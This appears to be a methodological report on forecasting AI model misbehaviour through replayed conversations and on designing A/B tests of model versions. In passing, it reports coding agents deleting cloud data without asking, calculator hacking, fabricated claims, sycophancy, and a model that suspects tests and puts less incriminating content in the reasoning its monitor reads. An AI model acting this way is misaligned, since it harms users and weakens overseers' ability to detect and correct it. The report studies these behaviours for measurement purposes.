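Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since corrected. This is encouraging for replay because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask next month.

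The same reasoning applies to before-and-after comparisons of real rates. A change in the rate from one release to the next also has two parts:

new rate ÷ old rate = (new model on old conversations ÷ old model on old conversations) × (new model on new conversations ÷ new model on old conversations).

Replay estimates how much of the change in the real rate comes from the new model. The rest comes from changes in the conversations, which for GPT-5.4 shifted the rate by a factor of about 2.5 in the worst category, although some of that may be chance. Most categories changed by less than that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a doubling in the real rate is not enough to show that a new model behaves worse.

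Some of the change in conversations comes from the new model itself. By a user's fifth message, a conversation with GPT-5.4 contains four of GPT-5.4's answers and the user's reactions to them. If a new model praises a user's business plan too warmly at the start, the user may propose something riskier later, and the model may go along with that too. This is an effect of the update, but a replay of old conversations misses it because the old model wrote the earlier answers. A comparison of real rates before and after release includes this effect, but also includes the effects of season and changes in the user base. An A/B test can separate it from those.

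### Which weeks to sample

The company must also decide how far back its sample of conversations should go. A long period covers more kinds of use and is less sensitive to season, but the latest weeks may be more like the weeks after release. Williams and colleagues chose a long period, using GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, which included the Christmas holidays. They checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts on conversations from 12 to 26 March.

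They later concluded that recent conversations might have been the better choice, because of the drift within deployments described earlier. If rates move that much under a single model, conversations from December may poorly predict rates in March, although some of the drift may come from edits to the system prompt rather than from the conversations. Using only the latest week is also risky, because an exam period or a big news story could dominate it. A team with enough data could replay several periods separately and check whether the forecasts agree.

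### What replay leaves out

A replay ends after one answer, so it can't show whether the user would have liked the answer, corrected it or stopped using the product. Replays therefore can't replace approval ratings or return rates. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates of misbehaviour.

Replay also misses rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at exactly that rate would appear once on average in 200,000 replayed answers, and would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

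The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had little testing. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only new kind the researchers knew of in these releases. Their audit would have found it before release, but they ran the audit afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. Auditors found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers take this to rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 answers, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

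Every rate depends on the grader, and for some categories the grader relies on the model's written reasoning. It counts a claim as fabricated only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning could therefore get a lower measured rate while misleading users just as often.

### Replay in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and reported biases that were sometimes significant. The replay suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, perhaps more for one model than the other. Comparing two replays doesn't remove a bias that affects them unequally.

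By July, the simulation was closer to real use. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself for the GPT-5.6 card, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5, in about 0.07% of answers, and bad answers about mental health roughly 40% less often. OpenAI's statistical test was lenient enough that about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed, and OpenAI did not correct for checking many categories.

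Replay is harder for agents, which use tools to edit files or send requests. A company can't let an unreleased model repeat a January task on today's live systems, where it might delete something. OpenAI has another language model simulate realistic tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judging model one real and one simulated continuation of a task and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

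OpenAI has since used such replays to forecast serious overreach by its coding agents, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an increase over GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. This was a useful check on the forecast because the employee data came from real work rather than a simulation.

The forecast for GPT-6 Astra was an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious overreach in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's, a fall of 53%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but in 9.6% of the tasks GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

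When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This exclusion doesn't account for suspicions that the model didn't write down. The same card reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor reads to find misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra probably overreached less often, but the true reduction could be smaller than 53%.

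### Replay without access to private conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

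*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect a typical change between releases. Replaying WildChat conversations did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, even though the conversations predate the model.

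Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Leaving it out raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it made forecasts of how often models hide their uncertainty about three times worse.

A public collection also lets researchers compare models from different companies, which don't share private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may have favoured OpenAI's models.

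WildChat works much less well for agent-related behaviour. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as false claims of finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled the long, tool-based tasks that people now give to agents.

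## Designing an A/B test of two model versions

Replaying recorded conversations doesn't show how users would react to a new model's replies, so a model that does well in replay still needs a test on real users. Checks on simulated or recorded conversations can favor the worse model. *DIAL* (2025) describes chatbot models that developers fine-tuned on simulated conversations to make problems rarer. In the A/B test that followed, these models caused problems more often than the control models did.

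GitHub Copilot suggests edits as programmers type. Microsoft screens new models for it on offline benchmarks before trying them on users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmark scores with the results of 20 completed A/B tests. None of the associations it reports between the two is statistically reliable, but with at most ten tests from each phase of the project, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate one.

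### What random assignment cancels

Companies usually assign users by running each account number through a function that works like a coin flip but always gives the same result for the same account. Each arm's average then has these parts:

new version's arm = B₁ + S + effect

control arm = B₀ + S

B₁ and B₀ are what the two groups would score with the old version in an ordinary week, and S is whatever this particular week adds or subtracts. Subtracting one line from the other gives

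difference = effect + (B₁ − B₀).

Running both versions over the same period removes S, even if the team doesn't know what caused it. Random assignment makes B₁ − B₀ zero on average, so only chance differences remain. The test needs both the shared period and random assignment. For example, comparing subscription plans during the GPT-6 rollout would have removed S but not B₁ − B₀.

A team can check whether the two arms were similar before the test began. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes tests that assigned customers at random, so both arms were exposed to the same season and marketing campaigns. The researchers also compared the arms' records from before the test, including how often chats went to a human, and found no material differences.

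The control arm helps only with measures the team takes in both arms. During an internal A/B test of a Copilot model, Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the most active users, all of whom had the new version, and asked how that week's suggestions compared with earlier weeks. Of the 25 who replied, 3 noticed an improvement and 22 noticed no difference. Microsoft didn't ask users in the control arm, so the survey was a before-and-after comparison inside an A/B test.

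An A/B test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the arms, which may include more than the model. When Gong and colleagues replaced only the Copilot model, users dismissed 12.24% more suggestions. In a separate test, they combined the same new model with four changes to the editor software, and dismissals fell by 10.06%. One of those changes, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, cut dismissals by 22.40% when they tested it alone. The whole package reduced dismissals, but the new model probably didn't do so by itself.

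Prompts written for the old model can also bias a test in its favour. Khan Academy, an education non-profit, first tests a new model for its Khanmigo tutor with such prompts. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this bias in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, and they run follow-up tests with tailored prompts when needed.

### Assigning users, conversations or messages

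The team must decide what the coin flip applies to. Smaller units give more data points but let the two versions mix.

| Unit | What stays on one version | How the versions can still mix | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Every conversation in an account | Second accounts, shared documents | Return rate, ratings over several weeks |
| Conversation | Every answer in one chat | Saved memories, habits the user has learned | Success at one task, ratings within the chat |
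| Message | One answer | Earlier answers in the same chat | Speed, errors, choices between two answers |

If an A/B test assigns each message separately, the old model may write the first two answers in a chat and the new model the third. If the new model then misunderstands a request because the old model's summary was wrong, the failure counts against the new model. Assigning whole conversations avoids this problem within a chat, but many chatbots save facts and preferences for later chats. If the new version saves a note that a user is vegetarian, the old version may use it a week later and get credit for a better recipe.

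Assigning each user to one model version keeps the two versions from mixing in that user's memory and chat history. A person can still be exposed to both versions if they have a work account in one arm and a personal account in the other, or if they edit a document with colleagues in a different arm. Two people who share an account get the same version, so the versions don't mix, but the account's ratings come from both people. For products that teams use together, the company can assign each workplace to a single version.

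Mixing usually makes the versions look more alike. Suppose 10% of the control arm's use really involves the new version, and 10% of the new arm's use involves the old one. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the measured difference is

(1 − 0.1 − 0.1) × true effect = 80% of the true effect.

A real gain of one point then appears as 0.8.

GrowthBook's *How to A/B Test AI*, a guide from a company that sells testing software, recommends assignment by user for products that people return to. Khan Academy uses GrowthBook's software but assigns most Khanmigo tests by conversation to get more data points, switching to assignment by user for large interface changes. In one test by conversation, GPT-4.1 gave away the final answer 96.66% less often than GPT-4o, and conversations had 9.93% more turns. The same student could get both models in that test, which is unlikely to have produced an effect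 that large but matters more for measures that depend on what students learn over several chats. Udeshi and colleagues report that students soon find new ways to coax answers out of a changed tutor, and a student in both arms can use a trick learned in one arm in the other.

When a test assigns users at random, the analysis must also treat users, rather than prompts, as the independent units. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a test that randomly assigned users of Meta's AI chatbot to a baseline model or one of two models trained with a reward for answers likely to receive a heart reaction. About 0.1% of the baseline model's answers got a heart, and the rate was 9.7% higher with one of the new models and 28% higher with the other. The researchers calculated the uncertainty as if the million prompts in each arm were independent, although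 some users wrote many prompts and some give hearts far more readily than others.

If each user writes m prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same user, the true variance is larger by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten prompts per user and a correlation of 0.02, the variance would increase by a factor of 1.18, enough to make the 9.7% increase (p = 0.034) statistically insignificant. The 28% increase would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large. Averaging each user's outcomes first, as Microsoft does for most Copilot measures, avoids the problem.

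### How many users the test needs

For two equal arms, the usual formula for the number of users in each is

n = 16σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest effect the team wants to detect and σ² is the variance of the measure between users. Twitter's *Bucket size estimation for A/B experiments* sets out the assumptions. The significance level is 5%, so an update with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. The power is 80%, so a real effect of size Δ has an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The 16 comes from rounding 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power.

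Suppose 80% of users approve of the old version, counting one rating per user, and the team wants to detect a change of one percentage point. For a yes-or-no measure, σ² = p(1 − p), so here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and

n = 16 × 0.16 / 0.01² = 25,600 rated users per arm.

If only 2% of users leave a rating, the team needs 25,600 / 0.02 = 1.28 million users per arm. To detect a difference of half a point, it would need four times as many, or 5.12 million.

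An A/B test can need more users than even a large website has. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated eight tests of common website designs, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. That was too few to measure effects on revenue per user or purchase rates within a practical time, so they used measures such as clicks instead.

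Splitting users equally between the two versions requires the fewest users in total. If only 10% of users get the new version, the test needs about 2.8 times as many users for the same precision, or 7.1 million instead of 2.56 million in the approval example. But only 0.7 million of them get the new version, compared with 1.28 million in the equal split. A company with plenty of users may prefer the unequal split for an update that could do harm.

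The size of the test matters just as much when the company only wants to confirm that a cheaper or faster model is no worse. With Copilot's new model and editor changes, the amount of suggested text that users accepted and still had five minutes later fell by 2.42%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points either way. The change was not statistically significant, but the true effect could have been a fall of more than 8%. Gong and colleagues note that a non-significant result does not show that two versions are equivalent. A better rule is to choose the largest acceptable fall in advance and release the model only if every value within the margin of error is better than that limit.

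### Who leaves the ratings

The 25,600 raters in the example are 2% of the users, and they chose whether to rate. In Meta's test, the reactions were even rarer and clustered in a few kinds of chat, including personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the AI. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Someone who used the chatbot for spreadsheets probably had little influence on the result. People rate more often in some products than others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports about 0.39 million customer ratings for 2.56 million support chats at Alibaba, or 15%.

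Random assignment makes the users in the two arms comparable, but the users who choose to rate answers may still differ between arms. Suppose each arm has a million users. In the control arm, 16,000 press thumbs-up and 4,000 press thumbs-down, for an approval rate of 80%. The new version is no better, but it ends its answers with an apology, so 200 annoyed users don't press thumbs-down. Approval rises to 16,000 / 19,800 = 80.8%, almost the one-point gain the team hoped to detect.

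The team can catch this by reporting thumbs-up and thumbs-down separately, each as a share of all assigned users. Dmitriev and colleagues give a similar example from Microsoft's MSN home page, where moving a block of links higher cut its click rate by 40%. Clicks rose by 74%, but views of the block rose by 200%. Revenue also rose, and the experimenters judged the change a success.

### A sound use of earlier data

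Data from before the release can make an A/B test more precise. Some users approve of nearly everything and others of very little, and this variation hides small effects. In 2013 Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced a method called CUPED that removes the part of the variation that past behaviour predicts. For each user, take the outcome Y during the test and the same measure X from before it, and calculate

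adjusted Y = Y − θ(X − X̄), with θ = cov(X, Y) / var(X).

Here X̄ is the average of X over both arms, and θ measures how strongly past values predict present ones. The method then compares the arms' adjusted averages. If ρ is the correlation between X and Y, the variance falls to

var(adjusted Y) = (1 − ρ²) × var(Y).

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, so the test in the approval example would need 19,200 raters per arm instead of 25,600. On Microsoft's Bing search engine, the method cut variance by about 50%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, so the same test could run with half as many users. Major testing platforms have since adopted and extended the method (Deng, Xifara and colleagues, 2023).

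Suppose approval during the test is 1.2 points higher in the new version's arm. By chance, that arm's users also had higher approval before the test, at 80.4% against 80.0% in the control arm. If θ is 0.5, the adjusted effect is 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 point.

CUPED uses pre-experiment data only to correct for chance imbalances between the arms. Unlike in a before-and-after comparison, the counterfactual still comes from the control arm.

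X must use only data from before the test. If it included the first days of the test, the update could change X, and the adjustment would then remove part of the update's effect. CUPED also helps little for users without a history, and most users have no earlier ratings. The team can use other earlier data for them, such as how often they chatted, but it usually predicts approval less well.

### Checking that the test works

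Any significant difference in an A/A test is a false alarm, since both arms have the same version. A team can run hundreds of these tests without affecting anyone by repeatedly splitting last month's records at random. At the 5% level, about 5% of the tests should be significant. If 15% are, the calculation probably understates the uncertainty, often because it treats several messages from one user as independent. A/A tests on Meta's records, split by user, would show how much this matters for the heart reactions.

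The arms' sizes are the next check. If the company intended an equal split, it can calculate

χ² = (n₁ − n₀)² / (n₁ + n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of users in the two arms. Values above 3.84 occur by chance 5% of the time, and values above 10.8 occur 0.1% of the time. Teams that run many tests usually need a strict threshold to avoid constant false alarms.

Alibaba assigned 2,895 customer-service agents to work with an AI assistant and 3,045 to work without it. If it intended equal arms, the χ² statistic for this split is 150² / 5,940 = 3.8, which is unremarkable. The same percentages in a test of 594,000 users would give 379, which chance could not explain. Something would have removed people from one arm. For example, a new model might time out in long chats before the app records that the user was in the test. The remaining users in that arm would have shorter, easier chats and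 would probably seem more satisfied.

According to Dmitriev and colleagues, an unexpected ratio usually means the bias is severe enough to invalidate the whole test. Microsoft found no such mismatch in its Copilot tests. When Khan Academy assigns by conversation, it checks the ratio of conversations.

### Stopping on a good day

The 5% false-alarm rate applies if the team looks at the result once, at a time it chose in advance. If the team instead looks ten times at regular intervals and stops as soon as the difference is significant, an update with no effect has about a 19% chance of producing a significant result. The estimated effect is also likely to be too large, because the team is more likely to stop when random variation has exaggerated the difference.

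The team can fix the end date in advance, or require stronger evidence each time it checks the results. With ten checks, a significance threshold of about 1% at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5%. The test's duration depends on weekly cycles and how long users take to adjust.

Stopping a test early is easier to justify when the new version appears to harm users. A false alarm would make the company discard a good update, but continuing with a bad one would expose more people to harm. Microsoft stopped four of its 24 Copilot tests early, mostly after clear deterioration.

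### Picking the best of many candidates

A company that tests many versions on many measures will find some impressive results by chance. Microsoft reported 12 measures for each Copilot test, so the 20 completed tests involved 240 comparisons. If no candidate had differed from the old system, about 12 of them would still have been significant at the 5% level.

The 10.06% fall in dismissals had a p-value of 0.045. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 12 measures, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 12 = 0.004. The fall in dismissals doesn't meet it, but the 11% fall in the time before a suggestion appeared easily does. Gong and colleagues report this and add that the correction covers only the measures in one test, not the whole search through candidates. The test is therefore strong evidence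 that the new system is faster but weak evidence that users dismiss fewer suggestions.

Khan Academy ran more than 40 tests in five months. One of its lists of "significant" changes includes a 3.37% increase in how often students got the next question right, with a margin of error of 3.79 points. The resulting range includes zero, so the increase could easily be chance.

How often a significant improvement is false depends on how often updates really help. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a formula for this. If s is the share of updates that truly improve the measure, and the test uses the 5% level, then

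share of significant improvements that are false = 0.025(1 − s) / [0.025(1 − s) + power × s].

The formula uses 2.5% because half of the false alarms are apparent declines. With 80% power, about 6% of the significant improvements are false if one update in three helps, and 22% are false if only one in ten does. Low power raises the share further. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a website that reported a 337% increase in conversion rate from a new design, based on 12 conversions among 75 visitors against 3 among 82. They put the test's power at about 3%, which makes the result 63% likely to be false even if a third of such ideas work.

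Choosing the best result also exaggerates the size of the effect, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a team tests ten candidates, each against its own control arm, with 25,600 raters per arm. The standard error of each difference is 0.35 points. If all ten are exactly as good as the old version, the one with the best result will still appear 0.54 points better on average.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated eight website tests and found that every effect was much smaller than earlier reports had suggested. Only two effects were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. They think many of the earlier estimates came from tests that were too small.

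The cleanest remedy is to test the winner again on new users and report only the second result. A company can also shrink the first estimate towards the average effect of past updates. Amazon's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* develops this approach. If the true effects of past updates averaged zero and had a spread about equal to the new test's standard error, the best guess is half the measured effect, and a larger test would need less shrinking.

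### When one arm affects the other

Random assignment removes causes that affect both arms equally, but it doesn't help when the new version affects the control arm. This can happen even if the users never meet, because AI services share computers, stored data and sometimes training.

A model's speed affects how people use it. Gong and colleagues gave one arm an older version of a technique that speeds up Copilot by guessing what the model will write next. In that arm, suggestions appeared 11.44% later, and users accepted 7.87% fewer of them. In Khanmigo, shortening an intermediate step cut the time to a full response by 32.7%, and conversations had 4.65% more turns.

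If the new model will run at the same speed after release, its speed is part of the update's effect. But the speed may be a product of the test setup. For example, a new model that serves 1% of users on nearly idle machines may slow down when it serves everyone. If the arms share machines, a slow new model can also lengthen the queue for the control arm, a problem that freeCodeCamp describes for AI services that share a premium model. Suppose the new version raises approval by one point, and the longer queue lowers approval in the control arm by half a point. The test will then show a gain of 1.5 points, with the extra half-point coming from worse service for the control arm.

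Staff can also be a shared resource. In the customer-support tests described earlier, the same operators handled difficult chats from both arms. This keeps the quality of human help equal, but if a new version sends fewer chats to operators, waiting times fall for both arms, so comparing the arms doesn't show that benefit.

Caches cause subtler differences between the arms. Servers often keep the processed form of text that many requests share, such as a system prompt, to avoid processing it each time. If an arm gets little traffic, its shared text may be missing from the cache more often, which slows its answers. The team can reduce this difference by assigning equal numbers of users to the new version and the control arm, running them on separate, equally loaded servers, and leaving everyone else out of the comparison.

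Copilot also stores follow-up edits in the user's editor. If Microsoft assigned a model to each request separately, Copilot could show an edit from one model after switching the user to the other. Microsoft prevents this by assigning a model to each user instead.

A harder problem arises when a company trains both versions on feedback it collects during the test. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which a large recommendation service assigned each country either the old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published items more. In countries with the old algorithm, people engaged more with recently published items if their country's tastes were similar to those of countries with the new one. The old algorithm had apparently learned from feedback on the new one's recommendations, so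 it performed differently than it would have on its own, which biased the comparison.

In most A/B tests of language models, the weights stay fixed during the test, so neither version learns from the other arm's data. This leak can still affect routers or other components that a company retrains every few days on user behaviour. Training each version only on its own arm's data stops the leak but leaves both versions with less data, especially the one in the smaller arm. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, putting similar users in the same arm reduced the bias without withholding data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training each version with more weight on data that its own arm would probably have produced. This requires good estimates of those probabilities, which may be hard to get.

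Other tests running at the same time are usually harmless if each one assigns users independently. Suppose a separate test gives half of all users a new system prompt. Both arms of the model test then contain the same share of people with that prompt, so its effect cancels. The exception is when one change alters the effect of the other. If, in this example, the new model scores two points higher than the old model with the old prompt but two points lower with the new prompt, the model test shows no overall effect.

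The team can check whether the prompt changes the model's effect by comparing that effect in the two prompt groups, but this comparison needs about four times as many users as the main test to detect a difference of the same size. Khan Academy runs tests that might conflict on separate slices of its traffic, so no conversation is in both. That prevents the conflict but leaves fewer conversations for each test. It also doesn't show how the new model and the new prompt would work together, which the team needs to know if it plans to release both.

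## How long to run the test: novelty, learning and season

An A/B test measures an update's effect over the days the test runs, but the company usually wants to know the effect over the months after release. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team that A/B tests every update to its chat models and compares engagement over one week. Tests this short are common. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experimenters from 15 online platforms, reports that typical tests on those platforms last between three days and three months. It also cites an earlier survey of 13 organisations, which found that most tests ran for two weeks or less.

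### Three ways an effect can change

A novelty effect is a response to the newness of a change, so it fades. When a chatbot gets a new voice, people may talk to it for a few days and then go back to typing. A primacy effect is a poor first response that improves as users unlearn old habits. Until they adjust, people who wrote long, elaborate prompts for the old model may get worse answers from a new one that needs less guidance.

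Users can also learn behaviour that lasts. If a model often invents references, users stop asking it for them. This learning is part of the update's long-run effect, whereas novelty and primacy effects are temporary departures from it. A short test overrates an update with a novelty effect, underrates one with a primacy effect, and misses most of the lasting behaviour because users haven't had time to learn it.

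*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that if users learned to avoid a task with earlier models, an experiment may not show that a new model does it better until they try it again.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate any of this from the calendar. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, a paper from Microsoft, use a simple model of the average outcome in week t:

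outcome = α + βₜ + (τ + δₜ) × I.

Here α is a constant, βₜ is whatever that week adds or subtracts, τ is the update's effect in the first week of use, and δₜ is how much the effect has changed since then. I is 1 for users with the update and 0 for everyone else. If β₀ is the calendar term for the week before release, then

before-and-after difference = (βₜ − β₀) + τ + δₜ.

Suppose approval falls by three points between the first and fourth weeks after release. The novelty may have worn off (δ₄ = −3), or approval may have been lower in the fourth week even without the update (β₄ − β₁ = −3). In an A/B test the calendar terms cancel, leaving τ + δₜ, so the team can track how the effect changes.

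In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a model personalised to them and others used one that wasn't. How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Without the non-personalised group, the researchers could easily have credited those changes to personalisation.

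### A two-week test with the wrong sign

Suppose an update makes a chatbot more entertaining but slightly less useful, and its effect on messages per user after t days is

effect = −1 + 5 × 2^(−t/7) percent.

The novelty adds 5% at first and halves every week, and the lasting effect is −1%. The effect crosses zero when 2^(−t/7) = 1/5, which is at t = 7 × log₂ 5, or about 16 days. The average over the first T days is

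average effect = −1 + 35 × (1 − 2^(−T/7)) / (T × ln 2) percent.

| Week | Effect in that week | Average since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.6% | +2.6% |
| 2 | +0.8% | +1.7% |
| 3 | −0.1% | +1.1% |
| 4 | −0.5% | +0.7% |
| 8 | −1.0% | −0.1% |

A 14-day test shows a gain of about 1.7%, so the company releases an update that will eventually reduce messages by 1%. Running the test longer helps little if the team looks only at the overall average, which stays positive until about day 50. The weekly figures give a much earlier warning, because the effect falls by more than two-thirds between the first week and the second.

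Some teams discard the first few days. In this example, dropping the first week of a 14-day test would still leave a gain of 0.8%. According to *When Both Sides Adapt*, whether to drop it depends on what the team wants to know. Users in both arms bring similar prompts at the start, so the early data are best for comparing how two models handle the same requests. Later, users have adapted their prompts to the model they got, so the later data are better for predicting long-run performance.

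Reversals like this one seem to be rare. The experimenters whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that effects often shrink or grow but seldom change sign. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

This is only partly reassuring for chatbots, because most model updates change the quality of the answers, and the experimenters listed changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are more likely. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies run long tests mainly on their most significant changes.

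Effects on how often people return can be especially slow to appear. On social media, changes to content ranking take about a month to reach half of their long-run effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its long-run level exponentially, an update that will eventually raise daily users by 2% would show an average gain of only about 0.3% over a two-week test, which the team could mistake for no effect.

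### How to tell whether an effect is changing

The simplest method is to plot the effect by days since first exposure. The team counts days from each user's first use of the product during the test, then subtracts the control arm's average from the new arm's on day 1, day 2 and so on. Counting from a calendar date blurs the pattern, because on a given date some users are new to the update and others have had it for a week.

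Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's msn.com home page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the difference in clicks on the button shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers think users kept clicking because they expected Outlook.com, and perhaps tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test to avoid annoying users.

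The plot can also mislead because only frequent users reach their tenth day of use within two weeks. If the update does less for them, the line slopes down even though nobody's response has changed. The team can avoid this by following the same users throughout. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), based on thousands of tests at LinkedIn, reports that starting a test at a weekend can also produce a trend much like a novelty effect. It found real novelty effects most often in big changes that users explored at first, in notifications and badges, and in recommendations drawn from a small pool.

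A second check compares new users with long-standing ones. People who joined after the test began never used the old version, so the update isn't a novelty to them and they have no habits to unlearn. If the update leads long-standing users to send 4% more messages but doesn't increase the number new users send, novelty is a likely cause. But the two groups may differ in other ways, such as what they use the chatbot for. A gap between the groups that closes over several weeks is better evidence of adjustment than one that stays the same size.

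For a formal test, Sadeghi and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the ordinary two arms:

δ̂ₜ = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁),

where T and C are the averages of the new and control arms. Suppose approval in the new arm goes from 75% in week 1 to 73% in week 4, while the control arm goes from 71% to 72%. Then δ̂₄ = −2 − 1 = −3, so the update's effect has shrunk from four points to one. On msn.com, a version of this estimator that split each user's time in the test into two halves confirmed that the effect on total clicks was fading (p = 0.0083).

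The weakness of this estimator is that it counts any change in the effect as learning, including a change that comes from the season. Comparing early- and late-exposed random groups avoids the problem:

1. Before the test, split users at random into three groups.
2. Give the first group the update in week 1 and the second group the update in week 4. The third group keeps the old version.
3. In week 4, subtract the second group's average from the first group's.

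If approval in week 4 is 73% in the early group, 76% in the late group and 72% in the control group, the update raises approval by four points among people who have just received it and by one point among people who have had it for three weeks. All three figures come from the same week, so season can't explain the difference between the two effects.

This design needs more groups, so each group has fewer users. When it tracks learning day by day with k groups and n users in total, its estimate has a variance of 2kσ²/n. The two-arm estimator has a variance of 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between a user's outcomes in two periods. With 15 groups and a correlation of 0.5, this design's variance is 7.5 times as large.

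That advantage can disappear when users join gradually, such as when they enter a test the next time they open an app. In simulations from *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026), the two-arm estimator gave wider confidence intervals than the comparison of early and late groups (1.08 against 0.76) because it ignores everyone who joins after the first day. Combining every available pair of earlier and later joiners, with more weight on the more precise pairs, cut the width to 0.38.

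The last method is to give both groups the same version after the test ends. Any gap that remains between them, apart from chance, must then come from what the users learned during the test.

### Ad blindness at Google and notifications at Facebook

Google used the last two methods to study whether people learn to ignore advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that showing more search ads can raise revenue immediately but gradually make users less willing to click on any ad. They call this decline "ads blindness" and the opposite change, which happens after people see better ads, "sightedness".

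The team assigned browser cookies, as stand-ins for users, to two arms. Both arms first got the same version, to check that they were alike. One arm then got a different number or ranking of ads, usually for about three months, and then both arms got the same version again. If users who had seen more ads still clicked less often, they had learned to ignore ads.

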